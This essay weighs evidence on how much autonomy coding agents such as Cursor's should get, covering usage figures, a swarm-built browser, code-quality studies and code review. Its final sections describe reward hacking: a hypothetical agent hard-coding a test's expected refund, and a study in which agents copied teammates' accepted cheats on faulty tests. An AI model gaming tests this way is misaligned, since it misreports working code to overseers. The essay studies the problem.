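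This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust an agent, and it improves on the February essay by tying independence to a record of success. But a short record is weak evidence. Suppose the shop has to replace its yes-or-no refund mark in 200 places, and the programmer finds no mistakes in the first ten. If the agent were getting a quarter of them wrong, she would still find no mistakes in the first ten about one time in eighteen. After 60 correct fixes, she could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 5 percent, which still allows for several mistakes in the remaining 140. All of this assumes that the later fixes resemble the earlier ones. If the agent did the easy places first, she will be most confident in it when the work gets harder.

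Robbins and Lindh also report that at Cursor, new users of Projects merge 30 percent more pull requests, and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. They don't describe a control group or say exactly whom they compared these users with. Engineers chose how much to use the feature, and those with a migration to do had the most reason to choose it. Cursor's migrations involved hundreds of pull requests, so an engineer doing one would merge many with any tool. The sixfold figure is therefore weak evidence of what Projects would do for an average programmer. The 30 percent figure is more believable, though it has the same problem to a lesser degree.

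Truell seems to have said nothing new in public about agents' independence since SpaceX completed its purchase in August, though an interview may have been missed. His colleagues have continued to extend agents' independence. In September, Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* introduced Rollouts, a bot that follows a change from pull request to live use, flags anything that gets worse and acts to fix it. If customers' payments began to fail at midnight, for example, the bot might withdraw a shop's new refund button and the programmer would learn of it in the morning. In October, Lalkaka's *Introducing the Agent SDK* gave teams a way to define their own agents in code for recurring jobs, such as reviewing pull requests or investigating breakdowns.

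## Where the two cases part and what the evidence shows

In both of Truell's cases, a person decides what the software should do, but the cases differ in when that person reviews the work. In 2025 he advised programmers to specify a little, review a little and repeat, while the programmers he described in February 2026 hand over whole tasks and judge the results. One of his reasons for the earlier advice was that the models weren't good enough, so it matters how well agents now perform with less human involvement.

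### Does the person still need to step in during the work?

Cursor published the most relevant figures, which cover cloud-agent conversations that people started in June 2026. It grouped the conversations by number of turns, which is roughly the number of messages the user sent.

| Length of conversation | Opened a pull request | Share of those that merged | Ended in merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
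| One turn | about a third | 67% | about 22% |
| 12 or more turns | more than four in five | 59% | at least 47% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Long conversations ended in merged code more than twice as often, which might suggest that agents succeed because people keep correcting them.

The figures don't show that. Some one-turn conversations were probably just questions, with no code to merge. If 40 in every 100 were, the other 60 produced all 22 merges, and their success rate was 37 percent. People also choose when to stop, so a programmer whose agent badly misreads her first message may give up and write the refund function herself, which would count as a one-turn failure. She only gets to a twelfth message if she thinks the job is worth finishing. And some messages may have come after the pull request, because a colleague asked for changes. In those cases the pull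 request made the conversation longer.

Even if the extra turns did help, they needn't have involved step-by-step control. A programmer could leave after each message, come back to a finished attempt, and ask for something different. Doing that twelve times would still be reviewing results, and it is quite close to the short cycles Truell recommended in 2025.

Heavy users don't seem to watch their agents closely. In Cursor's most engaged group, 86.6 percent had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2 percent of users between the median and the top tenth. Nobody can follow every step of two agents at once. But these users may have more work that suits agents, so their habits don't show that watching agents less closely is safe for everyone.

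One attempt without feedback often isn't enough, even when the code passes its tests. In March, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, so current ones may do better. METR also stressed that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. The result suggests that someone should give feedback on the work, but not that the feedback has to come before the agent finishes.

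Cursor could find out by giving agents similar tasks and randomly assigning half of them to stop midway for corrections and the other half to finish before receiving comments. It would then need to compare the time people spent and the faults that turned up later, as well as the number of merges.

### Does quality last when people read less code?

In its most ambitious attempt to do without human attention, Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch in January 2026, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In an early design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, and with no agent in charge, they avoided the hard problems. In the design that worked, planners divided up the job, workers did the pieces, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.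 Using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, these agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

Truell claimed more in his announcement. He posted, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," and put the code at three million lines, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He said the rendering engine, which turns a web page's code into what the user sees, was "from-scratch" and included layout, text shaping and a custom system for running JavaScript. But he added that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post got more than six million views.

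Many developers were unimpressed. Jason Gorman, who runs a software consultancy, took the browser as proof that agents can produce broken software at scale. Briefly's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* contrasts Truell's post with Lin's, which didn't boast much about a working browser. When the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) first looked into the project, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, its automated checks had been failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor then added them, and Willison got the browser running. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Willison found this very impressive, and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing engine.

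The agents had borrowed more than Truell's post implied. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin and Willison discussed the project's outside libraries, including HarfBuzz, which shapes text, and Taffy, which handles some kinds of page layout. An agent had also switched JavaScript off because the part that runs it wasn't ready. Lin thought the agents should perhaps have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, but he had never told them how much they could borrow. Nobody could have corrected them during the week, because the system let people stop a run but not steer it. Truell had worried in 2024 about people handing over decisions in just this way.

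The browser is weak evidence about whether quality lasts, because Cursor never meant anyone to rely on it. Lin let agents submit code with small errors, reasoning that other agents would soon fix them and that the errors weren't piling up. Six months later, Lin (2026) wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

Cursor described a better experiment in its July post. It had its old and new systems rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, using only the program's documentation. Both systems had the same models and the same amount of time, and Cursor scored them on tests it had withheld from the agents. The new system did better with every combination of models. With Grok 4.5, it passed 80 percent of the tests in four hours, while the old system had such serious problems that Cursor paused it before two hours had passed.

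That is fast progress, and the agents couldn't tailor their code to the tests because they couldn't see them. But a database that fails a fifth of its tests is too unreliable for a business to use, and four hours is too short to show how well the code holds up over time. SQLite also has detailed documentation of how it should behave, and browsers have long public specifications. Most software has no comparable documentation, so agents would have to guess far more about what it should do.

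When nobody reads the code, the same thing can get built twice. Lin lists this among the faults Cursor saw in its swarms, where two planners unaware of each other designed the same concept in different ways. In May 2025, Willison had quoted a similar story from Alberto Fortin, an experienced developer who finally read the code Cursor had been writing and found the same method declared repeatedly in different files. Such duplicates may work today but cause problems when someone changes one and not the others.

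Better evidence comes from ordinary projects. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. They measured how much each group changed over the same months, so that trends affecting both would cancel out. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30 percent and a standard measure of how hard code is to understand rose by 42 percent, and these increases lasted.

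Most of that increase came from having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for the size and pace of the projects, they found no clear effect on warnings, and the rise in complexity attributable to Cursor shrank to 9 percent. So Cursor's users had much more code to maintain, and it was somewhat harder to follow, but it wasn't 42 percent worse line for line.

This partly supports Truell's warning about "shaky foundations", since more complex projects did slow down later. But by the study's estimates, complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel out the boost from Cursor, so He and colleagues suspect that many developers also got frustrated and used it less. They had no record of which models people used or how much of the code anyone read, and the tools they studied are now more than a year old.

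A study of companies by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago was more favorable. It found that organizations merged 39 percent more pull requests once Cursor's agent was their default, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). As far as the data could show, they were no more likely to undo those changes soon afterwards. The study compared 24 organizations that used the agent with only eight that didn't, and LeadDev does not name the models.

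Both studies could well be right. Companies often require a colleague to check each change, whereas half of the open-source projects had three contributors or fewer. The studies also measured different things. The shop's yes-or-no refund mark would easily pass Sarkar's test, because it causes trouble long after the first few weeks.

Keeping quality high can also use up the time that AI saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial for METR in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large projects that they knew well and that had strict standards. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster. Their misjudgment is a good reason to be careful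 with testimonials, including favorable ones from Cursor's own engineers.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers who had used newer tools since August 2025. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers from the original trial and 4 percent less for the new recruits, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR believes the true speedup was larger because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 percent held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. The follow-up wasn't limited to one AI model, and METR calls its data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect.

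None of these studies varied how much code people read, which is what the disagreement is about. A trial could assign some teams to read every change and others to check only the results, then measure a year later how long it takes to add the same new feature to each team's software. It should time agents as well as people. He et al. point out that complexity measures were designed for code written by humans, and some of that complexity may not matter if only agents edit the code.

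### Can reviewing results replace step-by-step control?

Faster agents make it tempting to skip reading the code. MIT Sloan describes a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding synchronous agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. That last step is a gain of about a sixth over what developers with synchronous agents already produced. MIT Sloan also cautions that higher productivity doesn't mean more products. Higher productivity also leaves someone with much more code to check.

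In his February essay, Truell wanted to make code review easier with videos and live previews, but his programmers still reviewed the code. The programmer and author Ball (2026) wrote in September, in *What I believe about the future of software development*, that code review is "already dead" and that people will soon be unable to find a fault in a model's code in any reasonable time. He expects them to review the system and how its parts fit together, but not line by line or in pull requests.

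Ball's evidence is thin. He mentions a model that wrote 900 lines of code for a small electronic device, and the code worked perfectly the first time. We can't tell from one success, however impressive, how often such code fails. He also expects the full change to take a generation, so "already dead" describes only a few companies that are furthest along.

Ball still ends up close to Truell's 2025 argument. He expects most future bugs to come from people asking for the wrong thing. Reviewing results is a good way to catch those bugs, since the shop owner would notice sooner in the preview than in the code that a $20 refund should have been $13.33.

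It works badly for hidden faults. Suppose one of the shop's tests has a typo and expects a refund of $31.33 instead of $13.33. An honest agent would report the faulty test, but a dishonest one could add a line that returns $31.33 only for that test order. Every test would then pass and a video of some other refund would look fine, but a programmer who read the code would spot the odd line at once.

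An AI reviewer might spot it too. *'Never let the builder be its own reviewer'*, the headline of a TechRadar feature by Athow and Hale (2026), sums up the usual objection. An agent that misunderstood the request is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks its own work. But the rule only requires a different reviewer, which could be another agent. Cursor already sells a review agent called Bugbot.

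In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents check other agents, though not with Cursor. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems much like the one with the mistyped refund, in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the job honestly.

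Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In a further experiment, another gpt-5.6-luna agent read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only one of 172 cheats. This counts against a strict reading of the rule about builders and reviewers, since the reviewer was a second copy of the same model. But the case was easy because the cheats broke a rule spelled out in the instructions. A reviewer would have no such rule for judging how much the owner wants to refund for a shirt. The count of cheats also doesn't show how much honest work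 the reviewer rejected.

Cheating spread even after it was caught. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there went on to cheat, having learned from it how to pass a test that honest code couldn't. A warning from an honest teammate helped a lot if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82 percent when the record marked it as accepted.

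These results can't be used to forecast how agents will behave in Cursor's Projects, where agents leave notes for later ones. When Vaid gave a fresh agent a new problem and only an earlier agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, only slightly more than the 32 percent that cheated if it hadn't. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, which is less common in real projects. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

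Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests the agents can't see. That would catch the line written for one test order, because a hidden test would use a different order. It wouldn't catch card numbers in a log file unless someone had thought to test for that. A company could test whether people can stop reading code altogether by planting faults of all these kinds in real pull requests. It would give some reviewers the code and others only the results and an AI reviewer's report, then count the faults each group lets through.
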